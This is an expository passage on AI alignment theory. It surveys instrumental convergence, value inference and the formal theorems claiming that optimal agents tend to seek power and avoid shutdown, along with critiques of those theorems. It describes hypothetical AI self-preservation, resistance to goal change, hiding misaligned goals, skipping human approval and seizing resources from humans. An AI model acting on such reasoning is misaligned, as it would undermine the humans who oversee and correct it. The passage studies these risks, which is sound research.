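*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a newer version of the game, in which the human knows what she values and the machine knows what will happen. In one example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf, and its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way. On the operator's values, the grab has an expected payoff of −840 with the faulty bracket, but would have +430 with a sound one. She can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30% chance that it is faulty, so she values the proposal at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve it even if the robot asked. The robot expects this, and asking carries a penalty, so it goes ahead without asking and the stack collapses. If they had agreed that a question always means danger, she would have stopped it.

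The operator and the robot share a goal but evaluate the same act differently because they have different probabilities. People can also evaluate an act differently because they have different utilities, even if their probabilities are the same. Yudkowsky uses gun control to illustrate a disagreement about facts. Two people both want less crime, but one believes that banning guns will reduce it and the other believes that a ban will increase it. If they came to share beliefs, they would also agree about the ban. He doubts that the two sides in arguments about female circumcision similarly share the goal of treating women fairly and disagree only about how to achieve it.

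People who disagree only about facts often conclude that their opponents have monstrous values. Yudkowsky finds it implausible that the other side in the gun debate wants people to die. He suggests that people confuse disagreements about facts with disagreements about values because "we should ban guns" and "we should save lives" feel like the same kind of belief.

Real disputes can involve both kinds. Reducing crime is a means to ends such as human life and happiness. A supporter of gun rights may want less crime and also value freedom, either for its own sake or for what it leads to. A useful test is to ask each person what they would support if the facts were different. Someone who would still oppose a gun ban after becoming convinced that it saves lives must care about something besides saving lives. The answers are only rough evidence, since people don't fully know where their values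 came from, and a badly chosen dilemma can mislead them.

### Why behaviour alone does not reveal values

The shopper may leave her keys at home and walk to the kiosk for at least two reasons. She may think the shop is probably empty, or she may be sure it has chocolate but prefer a walk. Expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities, so a change in either can lead to the same choice.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives a more extreme example. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which only one possible pair of cards in Bob's hand can beat. She calls his bet. She might want the money and think he is unlikely to have those cards. Or she might be attracted to Bob, want him to enjoy winning, and have decided from his confident play that he has them. The two goals are opposites in this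 hand, but each leads her to call when combined with the right belief.

Call whatever turns a person's goals into behaviour their "planner," including their biases, mistakes and false beliefs. They then prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. This is true because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour. Observing more behaviour doesn't help identify the person's goals, since the result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

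Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with this kind of problem, doesn't work here. The simplest explanations of anyone's behaviour include that they want nothing and act as they do regardless, and that they want to do exactly what they do at every moment. For every sensible account on which someone pursues certain goals fairly well, there is an equally simple one on which they pursue the opposite goals equally badly. Their proofs assume a reasonable measure of simplicity. They also conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones, citing evidence that people from different cultures, and even the same person at different times, judge rationality differently.

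People nonetheless guess each other's goals all the time, and often agree, because they share assumptions about how goals lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions." The simplest is that people usually choose what they expect to serve their goals. With that assumption, an observer can learn what Alice wants by watching her when she knows Bob's cards. If she knows that she has the better hand and still folds, a mistaken belief about the cards can't explain her choice, so she wasn't after the money.

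A common refinement allows for random mistakes, with worse mistakes being rarer. This fits many data sets better, but when people make the same mistake repeatedly, the observer takes it for a preference. Some researchers therefore model particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and estimate them together with the person's goals. Another approach is to look inside the agent. If Alice were a program that estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called when it was above one half, she would be playing for money. The observer would still have to assume that the quantity labelled as her chance of winning was labelled correctly.

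The off-switch game also needs an assumption of this kind. The robot treats being switched off as evidence that its act was bad because it assumes that the human tends to choose what she prefers. If it thought she was equally likely to be someone who always chooses the opposite, it would learn nothing from her decision. In the example with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, deferring would then be worth 1, while acting at once would still be worth 2. The robot can't learn from her behaviour alone which kind of human she is, so its designers have to build the assumption in.

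## The argument that different goals call for the same means

The shopper values car keys because she wants chocolate, and the brother values penicillin because he wants his sister to live. Although their different goals call for different means, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an observer can predict something about what an agent would do from knowing only that it has a goal. Bostrom developed the argument four years later.

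According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), Omohundro argued from microeconomics that any efficient goal-directed system will have certain sub-goals whatever its main goal is, without anyone needing to program them in. He called them "drives," meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge. We wouldn't normally say that people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, although doing so keeps them out of trouble that would interfere with most of their goals.

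Bostrom starts from his orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A very capable machine might want only to calculate digits of pi. His instrumental convergence thesis adds that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He expects this to be truer of more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to notice what would help.

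### Five means and the reason for each

Survival comes first on Bostrom's list. If an agent's goal extends into the future, the agent can often make success more likely by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to survive. That reason lasts only as long as the agent's survival helps achieve the goal. A robot that wants to fetch one coffee has to survive until the coffee arrives, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out, while an agent with a large, open-ended goal has to survive much longer. A program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy, as long as something remains that will work towards the goal.

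An agent has a similar reason to keep its present terminal values. An agent whose goal is to make paperclips will make more of them if it keeps that goal, so it should try to stop anyone from changing the goal. The argument doesn't apply to instrumental values, which an agent should revise whenever it learns something relevant. It also has exceptions. If part of a utility function takes up a lot of memory and will almost never affect a decision, the agent may do better to delete it. An agent may also have a terminal value that concerns its own values, such as wanting to become compassionate. People who decide to have a child often accept a change in their values, since they expect to love the child for its own sake even if they don't particularly like children yet.

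The third item is better thinking, which helps an agent make better decisions and so get more of whatever it wants. But an agent has no reason to improve abilities it won't use, and one with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. He expects agents to value intelligence most when their goals are nearly unlimited and they have a chance of becoming the first superintelligence, which could then shape the future as it liked.

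Better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent wants. For a program, this could mean algorithms that run faster on the same hardware. The agent has to weigh this gain against the resources needed to obtain the technology and learn to use it. What counts as better also depends on the agent's goals. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but the handloom weavers who expected to lose their livelihoods had good reason to oppose them.

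The last item is resources. Omohundro argued that all computation and physical action require space, time, matter and energy, so having more of them would help with almost any goal. Bostrom argues that this can apply even to goals that seem to need only a modest amount, and gives the example of a machine whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification, so it uses more resources to check, and then to check again. Each check adds less than the one before, but the machine keeps going if using the resources has no downside for it and no other action has a higher expected utility. An agent that can't gather resources easily, or whose rivals already hold them, may not find it worthwhile to gather more.

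Most of these means can be seen as forms of power. Tarsney gives survival as an example, because an agent that is alive has at least some power to pursue its goals.

### A more exact version

The phrase "a wide range of final goals" leaves open how many goals have to favour a means. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* offers a semi-formal answer. Take every program between 20 and 1,000 bits long in some simple programming language, and keep the ones that can serve as utility functions and run in a realistic amount of time. For each one, consider the best policy that an agent could find, given what we believe about the world. A class of policies X is instrumentally convergent if

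argmax over π of E[U | π] is in X, for at least 90% of these utility functions U

where π is a policy, E[U | π] is its expected utility, and "argmax" picks out the policy for which this is highest. X might be the class of all policies that gather more matter and energy. The best policies for making paperclips and for making diamonds would differ in detail, but both could belong to X.

Nobody has counted how many utility functions would qualify. Arbital calls the 90% threshold arbitrary and relies on an intuitive judgment about whether enough of them would. Its case for resources rests on four goals: making paperclips, making diamonds, keeping a button pressed for as long as possible, and filling many galaxies with happy beings. The button is the hardest case for the argument, since pressing it takes almost no energy. But a machine could always make the button more likely to stay pressed,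 for example raising the probability from 0.999 to 0.9999, by building another fortress around it or storing more energy for repairs. In general, an agent will use all the energy it can get if, for every plan, there is another plan that uses one more joule and has a higher expected utility.

Four chosen examples are weak evidence about all short programs. The choice of language also matters, because it determines which goals are short to write down. The definition is still useful for showing what someone would have to establish. Arbital also lists several things that the definition doesn't imply.

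The argument describes a default, which can have exceptions. Someone who loves a particular oak tree won't cut it down for timber, even if doing so would serve many other goals. Similarly, a machine would gather only the resources it needed if it had a limited task that it could finish with limited effort and its utility function penalised large effects on the world. Such a machine is possible, but its designers would have to build it that way on purpose.

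Convergence also doesn't require a built-in drive, just as the shopper didn't need a separate desire for keys. An agent will therefore drop a usually good means when it doesn't serve the goal. A chess program that defends its pawns in game after game will still sacrifice one when that gives it the best chance of checkmate.

Finally, a means can help with a goal and still be the wrong choice. If you want to go to San Francisco, buying a $20,000 plane ticket is better than doing nothing. But a $400 ticket is better still, because it leaves you more money for your other goals. To show that a means is convergent, we therefore have to compare it with the best alternative. Mining ore with a pickaxe fails this test, since it is easy to think of a better way to make paperclips. Acquiring resources does better, since it is hard to think of a better way that involves acquiring none. Arbital applies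 the same test to the hope that a powerful machine would respect property rights because trade is useful. Trading with humans might get the machine more paperclips than doing nothing, but fewer than it could make by taking everything.

Bostrom's own definition is looser, since it requires only that something raise the chance of success, without specifying the alternative. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. He considers one account based on probability and another based on fit, and concludes that neither supports the argument.

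### Does a rational agent have to keep its goals?

Of the five means, goal preservation has attracted the most direct challenge. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. But they argue that an agent is instrumentally irrational only if it fails to take a required means to a goal it has. An agent that still has the goal hasn't yet failed to achieve it, and once it gives the goal up, it no longer needs to take the means to it. So abandoning the goal never makes the agent instrumentally irrational. The ruler who gave up power to avoid killing his rival was coherent for a related reason, since he no longer had the end that required the killing.

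Several readers objected when Southan posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, under the title *a timing problem for instrumental convergence*. One gave the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal before she finishes. The critic argues that she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be.

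Southan and colleagues anticipated this objection. They answer that abandoning a goal can't make someone fail at a goal they still have, because the failure comes later, when the goal is no longer theirs. The critic replies that irrationality is different from failure. On this view, a person is irrational when they don't take a necessary means to their goal, and Marian is irrational in this sense on the first day.

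Whether an agent that maximises expected utility would agree to change its goal depends on how it scores the future. Suppose a machine has two days left and can make 10 paperclips a day. On the first day, someone offers it one extra paperclip if it will start wanting cakes from the second day, when it could bake 1,000 of them instead of making paperclips. If the machine scores both days by its current goal, it will refuse, because accepting would reduce its total from 20 paperclips to 11. If it scores each day by the goal it has that day, with one point per paperclip or cake, it will accept, because its total would rise from 20 points to 1,011.

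| How the machine scores its options | Keep the goal | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips on both days | 20 | 11 |
| Paperclips on the first day only | 10 | 11 |
| Paperclips on both days, overlooking that the switch will change what it does | 20 | 21 |
| Whatever it wants on each day | 20 | 1,011 |

Only the machine in the first row keeps its goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves theorems about how such agents differ. An agent that scores each future by the utility function it will have then, as in the last row, replaces its utility function with one that gives every outcome the top score. An agent that overlooks how a new utility function would affect its later actions is indifferent, so it may or may not change (in the table, it changes because of the extra paperclip). An agent that scores the future by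 its present utility function and foresees the effect on its actions resists the change.

The argument for goal preservation is about this last kind of agent. Its utility function ranks futures by how many paperclips they contain, whether or not the agent still wants paperclips by then. Similarly, the mother who pushed her son out of the truck's path could prefer a future in which he lived, even though she would not be alive to want it. Such an agent doesn't face the timing problem, because giving up the goal leads to a future that it ranks lower now. But the paper does show that having a goal isn't enough for goal preservation, which also depends on how the agent evaluates the future. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader argued that people will probably build agents that score the future by their present values, since humans and current AI systems seem to work roughly that way. Southan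 found this plausible, but pointed out that it is a narrower claim than the original thesis, which was meant to cover a superintelligence unlike anything we know.

Even an agent that judges the future by its present goal can have a reason to change that goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes many such cases. A machine built to make paperclips could adopt whatever behaviour produces more of them and keep its goal, but changing its behaviour may not be enough if other agents respond to the goal itself. In an extreme case, a villain who can read your utility function threatens to shoot you and destroy everything you value unless you change that function.

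In a more ordinary case, an agent might change its goals so that others trust its promises. Suppose Alice can be nice or mean to a paperclip machine, and her being nice would let it make 10 more paperclips. It promises her a reward that would leave it with 3 fewer paperclips. Once she has been nice, it will have no reason to give her the reward, so she doesn't believe the promise and is mean. But if the machine lets her watch while it changes its utility function to count a broken promise as worse than losing 3 paperclips, she can trust it. It then gains 10 paperclips and loses 3, so it ends up 7 ahead by the standard of its old goal.

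Miller and colleagues think an agent will usually want to change its utility function only if it cares how others treat it and those others can at least partly observe that function. A machine far more powerful than everyone around it would have little reason to make such a change. But closely matched rivals that began with different goals might end up with nearly the same utility function, one suited to surviving among each other.

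Such changes can turn an agent against its original goal. Suppose a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker form an alliance, and each changes its utility function to value both products equally. They then meet a third machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree, because their shared utility function values the extra thumbtacks more than the lost paperclips. The paperclip maker now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, although both changes looked worthwhile at the time. It could have prevented this by including in the first change a strong aversion to any later change that would be bad for its original goal.

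The agents in these stories judge each change to their goals by the goal they have at the time, which is the same reasoning that supports goal preservation. Omohundro had already noted that an agent could deter attackers by visibly adding a desire for revenge to its utility function. By this reasoning, goals should be stable mainly in agents that others can't observe, or that have little to gain from others' trust.

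### From useful to pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Goal Realization: some things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its power.

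Bostrom's thesis includes the first two claims and the idea that the first implies the second. Gallow examines how far such a thesis holds for agents with randomly chosen desires in *Instrumental Convergence?*, while Thorstad focuses mainly on the steps from each claim to the next.

Thorstad objects to the first step because agents have more than one goal. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the same point about survival. Staying in operation may help with one of an agent's goals but still be bad for its goals taken together, depending on what the others are and how much each one counts.

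Arbital's definition avoids part of this objection because it is based on the best policy under a complete utility function, which includes everything the agent cares about. Robbing a bank isn't Thorstad's best policy, just as the $20,000 ticket isn't the traveller's. But Thorstad still pursues money, since he hopes to be paid every month for his work. His example therefore counts more against predicting that an agent will use a particular method of getting money than against predicting that it will want some.

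The first step also assumes that we can usefully describe advanced systems as maximising expected utility, or something close to it. A common argument for this is that other agents can be exploited. If someone's probabilities are inconsistent, a bookmaker can offer them bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2025), which Thorstad cites on this point, Adam Bales doubts that such arguments show that advanced AI must maximise expected utility. Bostrom himself accepts that an agent that never bets, or never expects to meet such a bookmaker, may lose little by having some inconsistent beliefs, and that tolerating them saves effort.

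A weaker assumption may be enough for some of the five means. An agent that only roughly chooses what it expects to work can often still see that it has to keep running. It may not need to understand why a means is useful. Arbital describes a system that starts achieving its goals better after its programmers give it more computing power, so training reinforces whatever behaviour leads to getting more of it. But the less consistently a system pursues goals, the less we can infer about it from what would best achieve those goals.

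### From pursued to catastrophic

The second step concerns how far agents would go. Most people pursue money, few rob banks, and almost nobody tries to take over the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because people don't expect to succeed, but also because most don't find world domination appealing.

Bostrom's machine that calculates pi has no such reluctance, because its utility function gives no weight to people. More matter lets it build more computers and calculate more digits. It might cooperate with humans while that produced the most digits, but it would destroy them once it expected that to produce more. The second claim comes close to implying the third for a machine like this, but falls well short for one that cares about people as much as most humans do. The third claim therefore depends on what the machines people actually build will value, which can't be settled by counting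 all possible utility functions. Arbital also says that convergence by itself doesn't predict what developers will build.

Joe Carlsmith tries to fill this gap in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). His argument, in Thorstad's restatement, is that by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
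3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that results from problems with a system's objectives. He makes each premise conditional on the earlier ones, so a reader who finds any one of them unlikely can reject the conclusion. Instrumental convergence supports the third and fourth premises. If power helps with most goals, developers will struggle to find useful goals that power wouldn't help achieve, and a system with the wrong goals will probably have a reason to seek power.

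Thorstad calls the inference from misaligned systems to catastrophic power-seeking the "argument from misalignment." He objects that it depends on how badly the systems are misaligned. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would expect it to overthrow humanity. A catastrophe requires a system that cares far too little about humans losing power, or one that cares so much about something else that it would accept that loss. Proponents of the argument therefore have to show that developers will deploy systems with errors that large.

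Errors can arise when a reward leaves out something people care about. An agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants learned to put a bucket over its head. Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Errors can also arise when a goal works in training but fails elsewhere. An agent that learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful kept chopping as fast as it could in new environments until it had cut down the forest. Such errors may be hard to detect, because advanced systems are difficult to interpret and a system with bad goals may have a reason to hide them.

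Thorstad accepts that some errors of both kinds will occur and escape notice. But he argues that they are easiest to imagine in simple systems with crude, hard-coded goals, and that a system trained on text about nearly every subject is much less likely to make them. To illustrate this, he asked the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would infect all humans with tumours to speed up its research, and its reply rejected the idea on moral grounds.

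This exchange shows that the model could recognise the plan as wrong, which is some evidence against the kind of error in Russell's story. It is much weaker evidence about what a system would do with the power to act. By the orthogonality thesis, a machine could understand human morality perfectly and still not care about it. Thorstad also grants that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would gain nothing by announcing its plans, so asking it can't rule out that danger. His objection to the argument's structure doesn't depend on the GPT-4o example, though. Small errors in a system's goals aren't grounds for expecting catastrophe without some reason to think they will become large, and instrumental convergence alone doesn't provide one.

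Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents will tend to seek power, partly because informal arguments of this kind have not persuaded sceptics. Thorstad objects to those proofs too.

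## Mathematical results on keeping options open

Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The first leads to a single final state, where the agent will stay for good. The second leads to a hallway with k final states, and the agent can pick any of them. It cares only about where it ends up, and we know nothing about its goals. To represent our ignorance, we draw the reward for each final state independently from the same continuous distribution, so that ties have no chance of occurring. Each of the k + 1 final states is then equally likely to be the best one, and k of them lie behind the second door:

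P(the second door is better) = k/(k + 1)

If the first door leads to one state and the second leads to two, the probability that the agent's favourite state is behind the second door is 2/3. With 99 states behind the second door, it is 99%. The agent takes the second door because its favourite state is more likely to be there, not because it values having a choice. If the first door means shutdown and the second means continued operation, most agents with randomly drawn goals will keep running.

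The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the k states all had to have the same value, they would count as one state, and the probability would be 1/2 for any k.

### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove more general results that don't need independent rewards. Their agent acts in a Markov decision process, and its reward at each step depends only on the state it is in. In their main example, it has three choices from its starting point:

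- It can shut down. Shutdown is a single state that it can never leave.
- It can go into the left room, which has an entrance and two further spots. It can stay at the lower spot as long as it likes, but from the upper spot it always has to step back down.
- It can go into the right room, which has the same layout, except that it can stay at either spot.

Once it is in a room, it can't come back out. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

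POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V_R(s, γ) − R(s)], averaging over reward functions R drawn from a distribution D

- V_R(s, γ) is the value of s to an agent that acts optimally for R;
- R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer influence it;
- (1 − γ)/γ turns a total over time into an average per step, so that power doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

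If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The lower spot in the right room has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. The lower spot in the left room has a power between these, 0.59 when γ = 0.9, because an agent that prefers the upper spot there can occupy it only every other step.

These numbers depend on the distribution. If shutdown is the only state that earns a reward, it has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a way to compare states that doesn't rely on any particular distribution.

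### Counting relabelled goals

Their solution is to group reward functions into orbits. A reward function's orbit is the set of all reward functions that can be made by swapping which states get which rewards, and a distribution over reward functions has an orbit in the same way. One quantity is at least as large as another "for most" reward functions, written ≥most, if in every orbit the first is larger for at least as many members as the second is.

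For example, suppose every state has a reward of 1 except one, which has a reward of 0. The environment has eight states, including the starting point and the two entrances, so the zero can be in eight places. If γ is between 0 and 1, the agent does best by avoiding the zero. Going left fails to avoid it if the zero is at the left entrance or the lower left spot, while going right fails only if the zero is at the right entrance. Right therefore beats left in two cases, loses in one, and ties in the other five.

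The theorems compare sets of possible futures. A future lists how many times the agent can expect to visit each state under a given policy, with later visits discounted by γ. F(s) is the set of all futures available from s. F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) if we can swap the names of some pairs of states so that every future in F(s′) becomes a future in F(s). If we swap the names of the two entrances, the two upper spots and the two lower spots, every future in the left room becomes a future in the right room. The left room's futures don't contain a copy of the right room's, because nothing on the left corresponds to settling in the upper right spot.

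The first theorem is that states with more options tend to have more power. If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then for every γ from 0 to 1 and all bounded reward distributions D,

POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ)

The second is that keeping more options open tends to be optimal. Suppose that the futures that begin with action a in state s contain a copy of those that begin with action a′, and that the agent can reach the states on either side only by taking a or a′ there. Then for every γ from 0 to 1,

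P(a is optimal at s) ≥most P(a′ is optimal at s)

The proofs pair up reward functions. If a reward function makes left better than right, swapping the rewards of the two rooms makes right better than left. Each reward function that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so at least as many favour right as left. More can favour right because going right also gives the agent the option of settling in the upper spot.

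In a simplified presentation of these theorems, Thorstad also applies the second one to shutdown and concludes that going left tends to beat shutting down at every discount rate. But the theorem's condition fails for shutdown. The agent must pass through an entrance before it can settle in a room, and shutdown has no entrance, so the left room contains no exact copy of shutdown. In the example with a single zero, shutdown beats the left room by two cases to one.

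Turner and colleagues get their result about shutdown from a separate theorem, for agents that care only about their average reward over unlimited time. Rewards collected along the way, such as at a room's entrance, don't affect that average. If there are at least two states where the agent could stay forever, then for any one of them, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else. A robot can pass through an ordinary state, such as a spot in the middle of a room, and end up elsewhere. It can't leave shutdown, so to end up elsewhere it has to avoid shutdown entirely. With independent rewards between 0 and 1, the right room is best for about 47% of reward functions, the left room for 29% and shutdown for 24%. The effect is modest here because the robot has few places to go. In Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost ends the game, thousands of possible outcomes are open only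 to a player who stays alive.

All of this depends on several assumptions:

- The agent follows an optimal policy, so it never makes a mistake about how to get the most reward.
- It can observe the complete state of its environment.
- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- The agent's goal is a reward for each state, added up or averaged over time.
- The environment is regular enough for one set of futures to contain a copy of another. Irregular randomness can spoil the match.
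- Every relabelling of a reward function counts equally.

Even then, seeking power isn't always the best choice for most goals. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which going to the more powerful state is a detour for most reward functions. This can happen because power measures the average value a state offers, while the second theorem concerns how often an action is best.

### Taking resources from a region the agent doesn't care about

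*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents an earlier model centred on resources, which the theorems so far leave out. The model's universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. The actions available in a region depend on the resources the agent has put there, and they can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states.

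Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, so that every state of the region has the same utility, and that it can follow a plan there that returns at least the resources it uses, as solar panels eventually return the energy used to make them. If the resources gained would let the agent achieve more in the other regions than it could without any outside resources, then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region the agent is indifferent to. A further theorem shows that this still holds when the agent does care about the region, provided that the utilities of the region's best and worst states differ by at most Δu and the gain elsewhere is greater than Δu.

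The proof is short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that it will seem trivial to anyone who found Omohundro's argument obvious. Any strategy that leaves the region alone does worse than the same strategy with the profitable plan added, since the plan sacrifices nothing the agent cares about. They wanted an exact statement of the argument because some critics had claimed that powerful machines would leave humans alone.

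"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" illustrates its model with a universe made of bits. Each region has m bits, each of which is 0, 1 or burned. Burning a bit yields one unit of energy, and flipping a bit from 0 to 1 uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose there is one region it doesn't care about, and the others start with at least m zeros between them. Every optimal strategy then burns all the bits in that region, or all but one. If the agent instead cares about that region too, it still leaves at most one 0 there, because it turns the others into 1s or burns them. In either case, people who lived in that region and wanted a particular pattern of bits would be unlikely to get it.

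Like Arbital's paperclip maker, the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model trades with the inhabitants of a region only if trading gains it more resources than taking what they have. Space contains far more energy than Earth, but the agent can use both, so this alone gives it no reason to leave Earth untouched. A critic would have to show that stripping Earth uses more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt this, since every square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day.

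The theorem assumes that the agent has a profitable plan and can carry it out, and that resources would help with its goal. The agent also effectively knows everything about its universe, and it is outside the regions, which makes its own survival awkward to represent. Tarsney points out that results depending on substantial assumptions about goals or the environment give only limited support to Bostrom's thesis, which is supposed to hold for a wide range of both.

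### From perfect agents to trained ones

Real agents aren't optimal and can't see everything. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the counting argument can still apply to them. The argument requires that changing an agent's settings can redirect its choices from one set of outcomes to a larger set, a property the paper calls retargetability.

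Suppose Pac-Man can end up in one of three ways: killed by a ghost, eating a cherry or eating an apple. Suppose also that these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has the highest utility in two of the six possible orders, so a perfect maximiser stays alive in the other four. An agent that always picks its worst outcome also stays alive in four, because death has the lowest utility in only two.

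In general, let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and suppose that each setting that makes the agent prefer A has n relabellings that make it prefer B, with no two settings sharing a relabelling. Then in every orbit

number of settings that favour B ≥ n × number that favour A

The theorem covers any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes. It doesn't cover an agent that always walks into the ghost, because changing the agent's settings can't redirect it.

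Turner and Tadepalli also consider *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. Suppose a designer rewards an agent for the items it holds at the end, weighting each kind differently. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any choice of weights, so it isn't retargetable in this way. A better algorithm might learn to reach a sword a few rooms away. If the designer values keys more than swords, the agent may stay in the first room with its key, but swapping the two weights will make it leave to get the sword. An algorithm that explores the whole level can reach many more items outside the first room, so more choices of weights will make the agent leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power. They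 argue this from the structure of the game and did not train any agents to test it.

The result also depends on what the rewards are attached to. Suppose the character in the game will die unless its first move is down. If the designer attaches rewards to the five possible first moves, then under most assignments the best move is one of the other four, and the character dies. Moving down is best under most assignments if the rewards are instead attached to what is on the screen a thousand steps later, because a living character can reach many more screens. Turner and Tadepalli regard the first kind of agent as less worrying but also less useful.

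These results still treat all relabellings alike, although training doesn't pick goals at random. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore consider only goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. They assume that the agent learns one of these goals and then faces a choice in a new situation between shutting down and avoiding shutdown. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown.

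Training might not determine how an agent ranks states it has never been in. If a household robot learned in a house with no off switch, its training rewards fit a goal that favours being switched off just as well as one that doesn't. Training determines what the robot does about chocolate in that house, but the counting argument can still apply to the states it never encountered.

Turner later became much more critical of how his original theorems were used. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his informal explanation of them, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment." His main complaint was that it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. The theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal. In practice, reward is a signal that changes a neural network during training,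 and as Turner and Tadepalli note, this doesn't ensure that the trained network will seek reward in new situations. He thought the later work on retargetability handled this more realistically. In 2024 he went further in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, where he rejected some prominent arguments about AI risk that rely on counting and warned that unsound arguments were influencing policy proposals.

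His criticism concerns whether the reward functions counted in the proofs have much to do with the goals of trained agents, and it doesn't affect the proofs themselves. One of Thorstad's objections is about the same question.

### Shutdown and disempowerment

Thorstad first objects that the theorems address the wrong claim. The argument for catastrophe depends on the claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity, but Turner and colleagues show that many agents would avoid shutdown. Shutdown avoidance would matter if a machine were trying to take over and people hoped to stop it by switching it off, but it gives no reason to expect the machine to try.

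Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents that care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but they say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking policies disempower anyone else. Power in their sense is only the ability to achieve goals, and an agent could want more of it to save whales, for example. Thorstad, following Gallow, adds that disempowering people might even close off options by leaving an agent with fewer others to interact with.

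The best reply to Thorstad uses Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem about taking resources. It applies to the places where people live if the agent cares little about what happens there and can gain more resources than it uses in taking them. An agent that wants to avoid shutdown also has some reason to remove people's ability to shut it down. Tarsney argues that instrumental convergence is more likely to predict what agents will do if they have a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. With these additions, the theorems support a conclusion about human disempowerment, but only for agents that are both very capable and largely indifferent to people. Thorstad is right that the theorems can't establish that the agents we build will be like that.

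### Dreamland

Thorstad's second objection uses the counting argument to reach the opposite conclusion. He replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move between any two states in Dreamland but can never leave, and it can do only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains copies of both rooms, so most reward functions favour going in.

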